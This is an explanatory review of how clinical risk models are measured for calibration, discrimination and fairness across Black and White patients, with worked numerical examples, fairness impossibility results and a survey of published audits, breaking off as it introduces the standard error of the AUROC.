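# Calibration, discrimination and fairness of clinical prediction models for Black and White patients, and the effect of training-set size

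## What do calibration, discrimination and fairness mean for a clinical risk model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that estimates a patient's probability of an outcome from recorded data. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as a stroke within ten years or death before leaving hospital. Many such models have been published, but Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, name only two that have clearly changed care: FRAX, for fracture risk, and QRISK3, for cardiovascular disease risk. A doctor may use the estimate to prescribe a drug or move a patient up a list, so errors can harm patients, and they may affect some groups more than others. In the United States, much of the research on these differences compares Black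 and White patients.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk (the word has nothing to do with unfair treatment here). Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In most of this literature, a model is fair if it does both about equally well for different groups of patients, but some of the natural ways of making that definition precise contradict each other.

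### Training and testing on health records

Older models use a handful of predictors, while newer ones draw on the whole electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests and drugs at a health provider. Researchers train a model on labelled records, each of which pairs a patient's history with the known outcome. A program adjusts the model's weights until the predicted probabilities fit those outcomes.

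*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, Columbia University, 2025) benchmarks prediction models on the records of about 6.7 million patients at a New York medical centre. For example, the models predict death in hospital for stays longer than 48 hours by patients with at least two years of earlier records. They use each patient's history up to the 48-hour mark to predict whether the patient will die during that stay or go home. The simplest methods count how often each kind of event occurs in the history, then feed the counts and the patient's age into a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The benchmark also covers foundation models, which learn general patterns from many unlabelled records before they learn a particular task from labelled ones.

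A model's fit to its training patients can partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so testing it on the same patients would overstate its performance. The Columbia team trains on 60% of patients, uses another 10% to choose settings, and tests on the remaining 30%. This is called internal validation because the test patients are new to the model but come from the same hospital. External validation uses patients from another place or period and usually finds worse performance.

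Both kinds of test treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but it is sometimes a poor measure of what a doctor cares about. Matos and colleagues cite the best-known example, which Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A model meant to find patients with high health needs had been trained to predict health-care costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of illness. The model therefore underestimated their needs, and testing it against recorded costs would not have revealed the error.

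### Race as a recorded category

"Race" in these comparisons means whatever category is in the patient's record. In the United States, the categories come from a federal standard set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 1997 version lists White, Black or African American, American Indian and Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander, and treats Hispanic origin separately. OMB (2024) replaced it with a standard that merges race and ethnicity into one question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) explains. OMB (2026) gave federal agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for the change. Hospitals follow federal categories at their own pace, so old and new categories will probably appear together in health records for a long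 time.

These racial categories record somebody's answer to a question, not a biological measurement. The answer is related to health mostly through how people in each category live and how others treat them, including how easily they get to see a doctor. Sometimes the answer isn't the patient's own. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of receptionists and clinicians who filled in the race field by their own judgement. Answers also change over time. Of 4.84 million people with answers in more than one US census since 2000, 7.2% had a race or ethnicity that differed between censuses.

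Race is sometimes missing or wrong in health records. Ouyang and colleagues linked the records of 5.86 million primary-care patients to census data and found that race and ethnicity were missing from the health record for 19.3% of them. Where both sources had an entry, the entries differed for 8.0% of patients, mostly in the smaller groups and relatively rarely among White and Black patients. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a less reassuring comparison with patients' own reports, in which health records correctly identified only 70.9% of Black patients, although they rarely listed other patients as Black. In a survey of 4,333 parents, *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* found that one of three health systems had misrecorded the race of up to one in five children. At Columbia, race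 is missing for 61.7% of patients, so any comparison by race there relies on information that most records lack.

### Ranking patients: AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or c-statistic. Take every possible pair made up of one patient who has the outcome and one who does not. A pair is concordant if the patient with the outcome has the higher score, and a tie counts as half:

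AUROC = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The result is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a different route to the same number.)

This section uses one invented example to explain all the measures. A model scores 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients. In each group, it predicts a 10% risk for 500 patients and a 30% risk for the other 500. These predictions exactly match the actual outcome rates for White patients, but the actual rates for Black patients are 15% and 45%.

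| | White, score 10% | White, score 30% | Black, score 10% | Black, score 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 50 | 150 | 75 | 225 |
| Patients without it | 450 | 350 | 425 | 275 |

Pairing each of the 200 White patients who had the outcome with each of the 800 who did not gives 160,000 pairs. The model orders 150 × 450 = 67,500 of them correctly and ties on 75,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (67,500 + 37,500) ÷ 160,000, or about 0.66. The same calculation for Black patients gives 142,500 ÷ 210,000, or about 0.68. On this measure the model does slightly better for Black patients, even though it underestimates their risk by a third.

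AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would get advanced surgery.

### Getting the number right: calibration

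Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the outcome. The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares totals:

O:E ratio = observed number of outcomes ÷ sum of the predicted risks

An O:E ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. In the example, the ratio is 200 ÷ 200 = 1 for White patients and 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5 for Black patients, because the model predicts a mean risk of 20% for Black patients and their actual mean risk is 30%. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women from a later period than its training data, it ranked tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but underestimated the total risk by almost a fifth, with an O:E ratio of 1.23.

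Totals can match while the individual predictions are too extreme or too timid. To detect this, statisticians fit a small logistic regression of the real outcomes on the model's own predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The coefficient b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. If b is fixed at 1, a is the calibration intercept, another measure of calibration-in-the-large. In the example, the slope is exactly 1 for White patients and about 1.14 for Black patients, whose real risks are somewhat more spread out than their predicted risks. This difference is mild, so reporting the slope without the O:E ratio would make the model look almost well calibrated.

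The expected calibration error (ECE) goes through the predictions level by level. Sort patients into bins with similar predicted risks, take the distance between predicted and observed risk in each bin, and average the distances by bin size:

ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |mean predicted risk − observed share with the outcome|

White patients have an ECE of 0. For Black patients it is ½ × |0.10 − 0.15| + ½ × |0.30 − 0.45| = 0.10. ECE has become standard in machine learning, and the Columbia benchmark uses it, but its value depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples. It also has no sign, so an ECE of 0.10 could equally mean that a model overestimates risk, which is a very different problem for a patient. Matos and colleagues therefore want ECE accompanied by a calibration plot, a graph of observed against predicted risk, for each group.

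A single figure for all patients can hide poor calibration in one group. The ECE for all 2,000 patients in the example is 0.05. If White patients outnumbered Black patients by nine to one, it would be 0.01, and most readers would call the model well calibrated.

Finally, the Brier score is the mean squared distance between each prediction and what happened, with the outcome coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not:

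Brier score = average of (predicted risk − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model's score is 0.15 for White patients and 0.20 for Black patients, but only a quarter of that 0.05 difference comes from bad calibration. Even with perfectly calibrated predicted risks of 15% and 45%, Black patients would have a Brier score of 0.1875, because an outcome that affects 30% of people is harder to predict than one that affects 20%. The Brier score is useful for comparing two models on the same patients but of little use for comparing groups with different outcome rates, and Matos and colleagues treat it as inessential for that purpose.

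### Errors at a threshold, and the gap between groups

Doctors often use a risk score to make a yes-or-no decision, such as treating everyone with a score of 20% or more. In the example, this threshold flags everyone with a score of 30%. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. It is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%, for White patients and 75 ÷ 300, also 25%, for Black patients. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 350 ÷ 800, or 44%, for White patients and 275 ÷ 700, or 39%, for Black patients. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which is 30% for White patients and 45% for Black patients.

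For any of these measures, the group gap is the absolute difference between groups. Here the gap is 0.02 in AUROC, 0.10 in ECE, 0.05 in Brier score, about 4 percentage points in false positives and nothing in false negatives. Jeanselme and colleagues have three racial groups to handle (Black, White and Other), so they compare each group with everybody outside it and report the largest difference:

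gap = largest value, over groups g, of |performance in g − performance in everyone else|

They do the same by sex and by healthcare utilisation (how often a patient has recorded contact with the health system in a year). An absolute difference doesn't show which group has the worse result. In the example, the model has a better AUROC but a worse ECE for Black patients. With three groups, the largest difference may not be the one between Black and White patients.

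The AUROC gap between two groups also doesn't show how well the model performs in either group. If both have an AUROC of 0.55, there is no gap, but the model is nearly useless for both. Matos and colleagues add that a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 may not have the same clinical significance as one from 0.70 to 0.60. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group than pursue equality above all else. Their review found 63 different fairness metrics in 42 studies, and only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. They recommend using AUROC gaps, but always with a measure of calibration.

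### Why calibration and equal error rates collide

Imagine now that the hospital corrects the scores of the Black patients to 15% and 45%. Nobody's rank within the group changes.

| | White | Black | Black, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Observed share with the outcome | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| O:E ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
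| False negative rate at 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate at 20% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Mean score of patients with the outcome | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| Mean score of patients without it | 19% | 18% | 27% |

The last two rows show a drawback of this correction. Before the correction, Black and White patients who went on to have the outcome had the same average score, and the averages for those who did not were within a point of each other. Afterwards, the average scores of Black patients are much higher than those of White patients in both rows. Black patients who did not have the outcome now average 27%, against 19% for White patients, and could reasonably object to the difference.

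Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model can meet three fairness conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same outcome rate. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that patients with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that patients without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups. A model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' outcome rates are nearly equal.

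Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a sister result for yes-or-no decisions, and it takes only a few lines of algebra. The setting was COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It was roughly calibrated for Black and White defendants but had a much higher false positive rate for Black ones. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. The true positives number N × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, and the false positives number N × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged people a share PPV have the outcome, so false positives divided by true positives must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Put the two expressions into that ratio and rearrange:

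FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right side of the equation. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their outcome rates do, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. In the example, if both groups had a PPV of 30% and a false negative rate of 25%, the false positive rate would have to be 44% for White patients and 75% for Black patients.

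If a model's only output is "high risk" or "low risk", calibration means that patients labelled "high risk" have the same outcome rate in either group, which is the same as equal PPV. The usual summary, that calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when outcome rates differ, is too strong. A score with finer steps can be calibrated and still give different PPVs at a threshold, as the corrected scores do (30% and 45%), which leaves some room for equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that the impossibility applies when the same output must have both properties. A calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates in the decisions made at one particular threshold, if the data are informative enough.

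In the example, the scores can stay calibrated while both groups have the same error rates at the 20% threshold. Starting from the corrected scores, the hospital could move about 47 Black patients, picked at random, from the lower level to the higher one, move 16 down, and relabel the two levels 16% and 42% to keep them calibrated. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 44%. But the hospital would treat 31 more Black patients who did not need it, the AUROC for Black patients would fall from 0.68 to 0.66, and no White patient would be better off. The groups' average scores would also still differ, so the example does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that calibration is hard to combine even with a weaker requirement on the score itself, that a weighted sum of the error rates be equal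 across groups.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated in two groups with different outcome rates and have the same AUROC in both. Developers can therefore aim for good discrimination and calibration in every group, and Petersen and colleagues argue that this is what fairness should mean for a risk score.

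### Which measure for which use

When a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold, calibration matters most near that threshold. The choice of threshold depends on weighing the good done by useful treatment against the harm done by needless treatment. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the 10% cut-off commonly used with ADNEX fits a belief that operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as needless surgery does harm, so up to nine needless operations are acceptable for each useful one. This reasoning works only if about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have a malignant tumour. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) conclude that one threshold is best for all groups if the model is calibrated in every group and treatment does the same good and harm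 in each, even if error rates differ between groups. They assume that the records measure the outcome equally well in each group and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold.

Whether bad calibration harms patients depends on the treatment threshold. In the example, a threshold of 20% causes no harm, because Black patients with a score of 10% have a real risk below 20% and those with a score of 30% have a real risk above it. At a threshold of 35%, the model flags nobody, so 500 Black patients with a real risk of 45% go untreated, and 225 of them have the outcome. This is a practical concern for heart disease, where US guidelines tie decisions on cholesterol-lowering statins to fixed cut-offs such as a ten-year risk of 7.5%.

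Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives, where t is the treatment threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the weight on false positives is ¼, so the model's net benefit for White patients is 0.150 − 0.350 × ¼ = 0.06, compared with zero if all of them were treated. For Black patients the model's net benefit is 0.16, but treating all of them would already give 0.125, so the model adds only 0.035.

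AUROC is the right measure for a waiting list within one group, because only the order of patients matters. Most lists mix groups, and then calibration matters too, because it determines how patients from one group rank against patients from the other. Suppose there are 500 places for the 2,000 patients, 500 of whom will have the outcome. With the original scores, 1,000 patients tie at 30%, a lottery gives each group about 250 places, and the programme reaches about 188 of the patients who will have the outcome. With the corrected scores, all 500 places go to Black patients and the programme reaches 225. The AUROC within each group is the same in both cases.

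The corrected list also gives White patients no places, though they make up 200 of the 500 people who will fall ill. Petersen and colleagues warn that when places are scarce, a score that is fair by their own standard can still lead to an allocation that many people would find unfair. They suggest that one might want each group's share of the places to match its share of the people with the outcome. Under that rule, White patients would get 200 places, and the programme would reach 195 people who will fall ill instead of 225. Whether the rule justifies missing 30 more patients is a question about justice that cannot be settled by measuring the model's performance.

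## How differently do clinical models perform for Black and White patients?

Audits of clinical models by race usually find a modest difference in AUROC, of 0.05 or less, and either group can have the higher value. Few audits report calibration by race, and most of the reported differences are small. False positive and false negative rates can differ much more, by 5 to 30 percentage points, but not always in the same direction. None of these audits was designed to test whether training-set size affects the gaps.

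### Ranking

Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, studied 6,940 patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system, of whom 4,109 were Black and 2,443 White. Within three years, 29.6% of the patients developed coronary heart disease, heart failure or a disease of the brain's blood vessels, such as a stroke. Their model is a logistic regression on eight predictors, including age, blood pressure, smoking and whether the patient is Black. Its AUROC was 0.712 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.696 to 0.728) and 0.689 for White patients (0.662 to 0.716).

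Given those intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.01 in favour of White patients to 0.05 in favour of Black patients, so the model may rank both groups equally well. Harris and colleagues also calculated these figures on the same patients they used to train the model, which overstates its performance. The effect is probably slight here, because correcting for it lowered the AUROC for all patients only from 0.730 to 0.728.

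By contrast, *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that discriminated less well for Black patients than for White patients. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences, and it takes in a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions in order. The researchers tested it on 987,693 US Veterans Affairs patients whom they had kept out of training, including 114,733 Black patients (221 with pancreatic cancer) and 553,383 White patients (839 with pancreatic cancer). For cancer within 12 months, the AUROC was 0.870 for Black patients (0.860 to 0.880) and 0.901 for White patients (0.897 to 0.904). For cancer within 36 months, it was 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients.

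The confidence intervals for the 12-month AUROCs do not overlap, but they look too narrow. With 221 cancers, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.03 either side of the AUROC for Black patients, three times the published margin. With a margin that wide, chance could just about explain the gap between Black and White patients. If the gap is real, it matters because the model is meant to select patients for screening, perhaps the 1,000 with the highest scores out of a million. In that top 1,000, the model's advantage over a prediction from age and sex alone was also smaller for Black patients.

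Zheng and colleagues think the gap probably arose because the training data included many more White patients. Their results for women make this explanation less convincing. Women were only 13% of the training patients and under 3% of the cancer cases, yet the model ranked women by risk about as well as it ranked men.

Hu, Cordella and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for racial bias and social determinants of health*, again found better ranking for Black patients. They used the records of 164,041 people at Boston Medical Center who had a diagnosis of hypertension or raised blood-pressure readings. The models predicted which patients had at least one systolic reading (the higher of the two blood-pressure numbers) above 160. The predictors included age, smoking, local income and trouble paying for food, but no blood-pressure measurements. Hu and colleagues trained separate logistic regressions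 on Black and White patients, from groups of 59,353 and 56,218. The AUROC was about 0.74 for the Black patients' model and 0.70 for the White patients' model. They give no intervals for these figures, but chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large.

The most consistent evidence that models rank risk less accurately among Black patients comes from intensive care, but most of it is from a single hospital in Boston, whose records are widely used through a public database called MIMIC. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability*, studied a popular benchmark model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They tested it on the Boston data, on patients at Stanford, and again at Stanford after retraining it there from scratch. The AUROC for all patients was 0.861, 0.827 and 0.872, respectively.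 In each test the model ranked risk less accurately among Black patients than among White patients, and retraining on Stanford data widened the gap.

The Stanford results are based on few Black patients. The whole dataset has 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, compared with 3,361 by White patients. At the recorded death rate of 9.3%, there would be about 33 deaths among the Black patients. The test set for the retrained model included only some of their stays.

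In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained a different model on the same Boston database, adding doctors' notes to the measurements. Its AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. The test set had 270 Black patients, of whom 24 died, and 2,229 White patients, of whom 253 died. With only 24 deaths among Black patients, the margin of error on their AUROC is roughly 0.10 either way, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

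Roller and colleagues put more weight on the AUPRC, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds. It was 0.45 for Black patients and 0.62 for White patients, and the difference was statistically significant. But the interval for Black patients ran from 0.23 to 0.63. AUPRC also tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 11% of the White patients, so the difference in death rates may explain part of the gap.

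How well a model ranks patients by risk may depend more on their age than on their race. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) reports a model that predicts death within 30 days, tested on 9,806 patients from a newer version of the Boston database. The AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across racial groups, and from 0.853 for patients aged 80 or older to 0.955 for those under 50. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern for CHARGE-AF, a score for the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) within five years. In records of 4.75 million Americans, 84% of them White, the score's concordance index (a version of the AUROC for follow-up data) fell from 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 to 0.57 at ages 85 to 90, while the differences between Black and White patients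 were minor.

Other audits' results are just as mixed. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes work by Coley and colleagues, who found that two suicide-risk models were less accurate for Black patients, and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, than for the general population. However, *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) reports that two opioid models in Michigan had higher AUROCs for Black patients. The overall tendency, if there is one, is towards slightly worse ranking for Black patients, but the three intensive-care audits come from the same hospital and should not count as three independent findings.

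### Calibration

Harris and colleagues measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), which works like the ECE but compares predicted risk with a smooth curve of observed risk instead of using bins. The ICI was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for White patients, women and men. An average error of 1.5 percentage points is small when almost 30% of patients have the outcome. Still, Black patients having the largest error is a little surprising, because they were the larger racial group and measures like the ICI tend to come out too high in small groups. Harris and colleagues suggest the reason is that the Black patients had a wider mix of risk factors.

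They also report an O:E ratio of 1.00 for both Black and White patients. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a logistic regression includes a term for Black race, the fitting procedure adjusts that term until the predicted number of cases among Black patients equals the actual number. The ratio for Black patients must therefore be 1 when the model is tested on its own training patients. Only a test on new patients could show whether the predicted and actual totals still match outside the training data.

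In the Stanford experiment by Röösli and colleagues, which is a better test, the model from Boston predicted an average risk of death of 7.0%, but 10.2% of the patients died. After retraining, it still underestimated risk in every group. Black patients had the smallest error in average risk of any racial group, even though the model was worst at ranking them by risk. A hospital that checked only average risk would have concluded that the model worked best for Black patients.

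In the newer Boston data, average predicted risk and observed risk differed by 2.4 percentage points for 895 Black patients. That exceeded the audit's limit of 2 points, and the researchers recommended correcting the scores before use. Patients whose race was "other" or unknown had a larger error, 3.0 points, in the opposite direction.

*Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) found no consistent difference in calibration between Black and White patients. However, Kartoun and colleagues found that the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which American doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, were generally better calibrated for White people, even though they have separate versions for Black and White patients.

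Zheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues compare Black and White patients but don't report calibration for each group. This is a serious gap for the hypertension models, because their error rates are hard to interpret without each group's calibration.

### Error rates at a threshold

Hu and colleagues first flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Among patients without a reading above 160, the model for Black patients wrongly flagged 27.7%, and the model for White patients wrongly flagged 5.9%. Among patients with such a reading, the model for Black patients missed 43.1%, and the model for White patients missed 73.8%. These differences are very large for two models whose AUROCs differ by only about 0.04.

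Different outcome rates could explain some of this. In the full data, 46% of Black patients and 29% of White patients had a reading above 160, so even perfectly calibrated scores would put more Black patients over the threshold. But Hu and colleagues write that they removed some Black patients from the data to lower that group's rate to 29%. If the tested patients had that rate, the published error rates imply that only 46% of Black patients with a score above 50% had the outcome, so the model would be overestimating their risk. If the tested patients kept the original rate, the figure would be 64%, and the scores might be well calibrated. Calibration results for each group would show whether the model overestimates Black patients' risk.

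The gap in false positive rates also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Hu and colleagues argue that missing a case of uncontrolled hypertension does more harm than offering support unnecessarily, so they lowered the thresholds until each model missed 25% of cases. The false positive rate was then 41% for Black patients and 47% for White patients. The gap had shrunk from 22 points to 6 and changed direction, although the models were the same.

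*Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model already in use. The study followed 1.8 million people in north-west London for a year after the model had scored them, and could establish whether 341,238 of them had hypertension. Of these, 5.8% of Black people (1,823 of 31,607) and 4.5% of White people (7,006 of 156,794) received a diagnosis. The model had flagged 38% of all Black people and 20% of all White people, a much bigger difference than the one in diagnoses.

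Ihenetu and colleagues then compared people of the same sex, age band and level of local deprivation. They report odds ratios relative to Asian patients, which can be divided to compare Black and White patients. The odds of a flag (the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) were about 11 times as high for Black people as for White people among those with hypertension, and about 12 times as high among those without it. So the model flagged a larger share of the Black patients who needed treatment, but also raised far more false alarms among those who did not.

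The London model's design largely explains such extreme ratios. It uses only personal characteristics, such as age, sex, ethnicity, language and religion, and census data about the neighbourhood. Among people of the same age and sex in similar areas, ethnicity is one of the few inputs that can still differ. Ihenetu and colleagues found that a simple regression on age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation performed almost as well as the London model (AUROC 0.66, against 0.67).

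The two heart scores that Kartoun and colleagues tested show that a model's design can determine which patients it misses. CHARGE-AF adds to the predicted risk of White patients. Among patients aged 75 to 84 who developed atrial fibrillation, a threshold of 5% caught a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients, by 16.8 percentage points (15.7 to 18.0). Among those who did not develop it, the score wrongly flagged a smaller share of Black patients, by 23.1 points (22.8 to 23.5). The PCE generally give Black patients higher risks. Among patients aged 50 to 59 who had a heart attack or stroke, the usual threshold of 7.5% caught a larger share of Black patients, by 23.7 points (22.8 to 24.6). Among those who had neither, it wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients, by 24.1 points (23.9 to 24.4). Both sets of figures come from the same American database, so differences between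 health systems cannot explain the reversal. These are the widest gaps that Kartoun and colleagues found by age, and for the PCE the gap in missed cases almost vanished by ages 70 to 79.

Some hospital models miss Black patients more often than White patients. Teeple and colleagues examined a model that estimates patients' risk of dying within six months so that staff can offer palliative care to those who might want it. They used data from 58,464 admissions of 41,327 patients to three urban hospitals in 2017. The false negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic White patients (2.3 to 7.8), and the false positive rate was 6.0 points lower (5.2 to 6.7). Overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed their higher false negative rate.

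Teeple and colleagues point to age as a likely cause. Black patients were younger on average, and being younger lowers the score considerably, so a younger patient who is dying is less likely to reach the threshold. This could happen even if the scores are well calibrated, which would fit the lack of a consistent calibration gap, but the patients missed would still go without a consultation.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) reports a similar result from an emergency department. The model's error rates differed between Black and White patients even though race was not an input. It identified 54% of the Black patients and 65% of the White patients who needed admission. Among patients who went home, it wrongly predicted admission for 11% of Black patients and 17% of White patients. Calibration was generally good across racial groups.

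In all six comparisons, the group with fewer missed cases had more false alarms, as one would expect if the groups differ mainly in how many people score above the threshold. The model flagged Black patients more readily in three of them (both hypertension studies and the PCE) and less readily in the other three. Whether a higher rate of flags is good for patients depends on what follows a flag. An unnecessary blood-pressure check does little harm compared with years of unnecessary medication.

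### Where the measures agree and part

The table gives results for Black patients relative to White patients. A dash means that there is no clear result by race to show.

| Audit and outcome | AUROC, Black and White | Calibration for Black patients | Missed cases among Black patients | False alarms among Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues: heart and vascular disease in stimulant users | 0.712 and 0.689 | Slightly worse | – | – |
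| Zheng and colleagues: pancreatic cancer within 12 months | 0.870 and 0.901 | – | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues: systolic reading above 160, threshold 50% | 0.74 and 0.70 | – | Fewer (43% against 74%) | More (28% against 6%) |
| Ihenetu and colleagues: undiagnosed hypertension | – | – | Fewer | More |
| *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*: admission, model without race | – | Generally good in all groups | More (46% against 35%) | Fewer (11% against 17%) |
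| Teeple and colleagues: death within six months | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | More, by 5 points | Fewer, by 6 points |
| Röösli and colleagues: death in intensive care, retrained model | Worse for Black patients | Best of any racial group on average risk | – | – |
| Roller and colleagues: death in intensive care | 0.86 and 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Kartoun and colleagues: atrial fibrillation (CHARGE-AF) | Minor difference | – | More, by 17 points at ages 75 to 84 | Fewer, by 23 points at ages 75 to 84 |
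| Kartoun and colleagues: heart attack or stroke (PCE) | – | Generally worse | Fewer, by 24 points at ages 50 to 59 | More, by 24 points at ages 50 to 59 |

A model's result on one measure is a poor guide to its results on the others. The Stanford model had its worst ranking and its best average calibration in the same group. Teeple and colleagues found a clear gap in missed cases but no consistent gap in ranking or calibration. Hu and colleagues found better ranking but far more false alarms for Black patients. Only Teeple and colleagues give a usable result for every measure, so there is little evidence on how often the measures conflict.

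### How often anyone checks

Most developers of well-known models have published no comparison of performance for Black and White patients. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited articles from leading journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None reported a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues had expected more reporting in the COVID-19 articles because these were written after such metrics had become well known.

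Rountree and colleagues found that none of the articles used fairness metrics, but by this they mean comparisons of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two groups have the same false negative rate. They add that comparing AUROCs by sex or race was "somewhat common", though the articles rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Of the 45 articles, 21 had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not have included any comparison by race. Of the 14 cardiovascular articles that did have such data, 13 drew more than half of their patients from one racial or ethnic group.

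In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four widely used models for predicting hospital readmission within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG system. Other researchers had tested these models in new hospitals and countries, but Wang and colleagues found no study that compared the models' performance for Black and White patients, even though Black patients in the United States have above-average readmission rates.

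Researchers who want to evaluate a model by race may not have enough cases when the outcome is rare. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) reports that, in some tests, models identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide. One test group contained twelve such patients and another contained only one, so sensitivity for Black patients in the second group could only be 0% or 100%.

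## How much of a measured gap between groups is real?

If the test set contains few Black patients with the outcome, chance alone can easily produce an AUROC gap of 0.05, which is as large as most gaps in published audits. A gap too large to be explained by chance may still reflect a more varied mix of patients in one group rather than worse predictions for the other. Finding no gap doesn't rule out a problem, because the recorded outcome may understate illness in one group, or the model's overestimates and underestimates of risk may cancel out in the group's average.

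### Chance

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the value that an unlimited number of patients would give:

standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}

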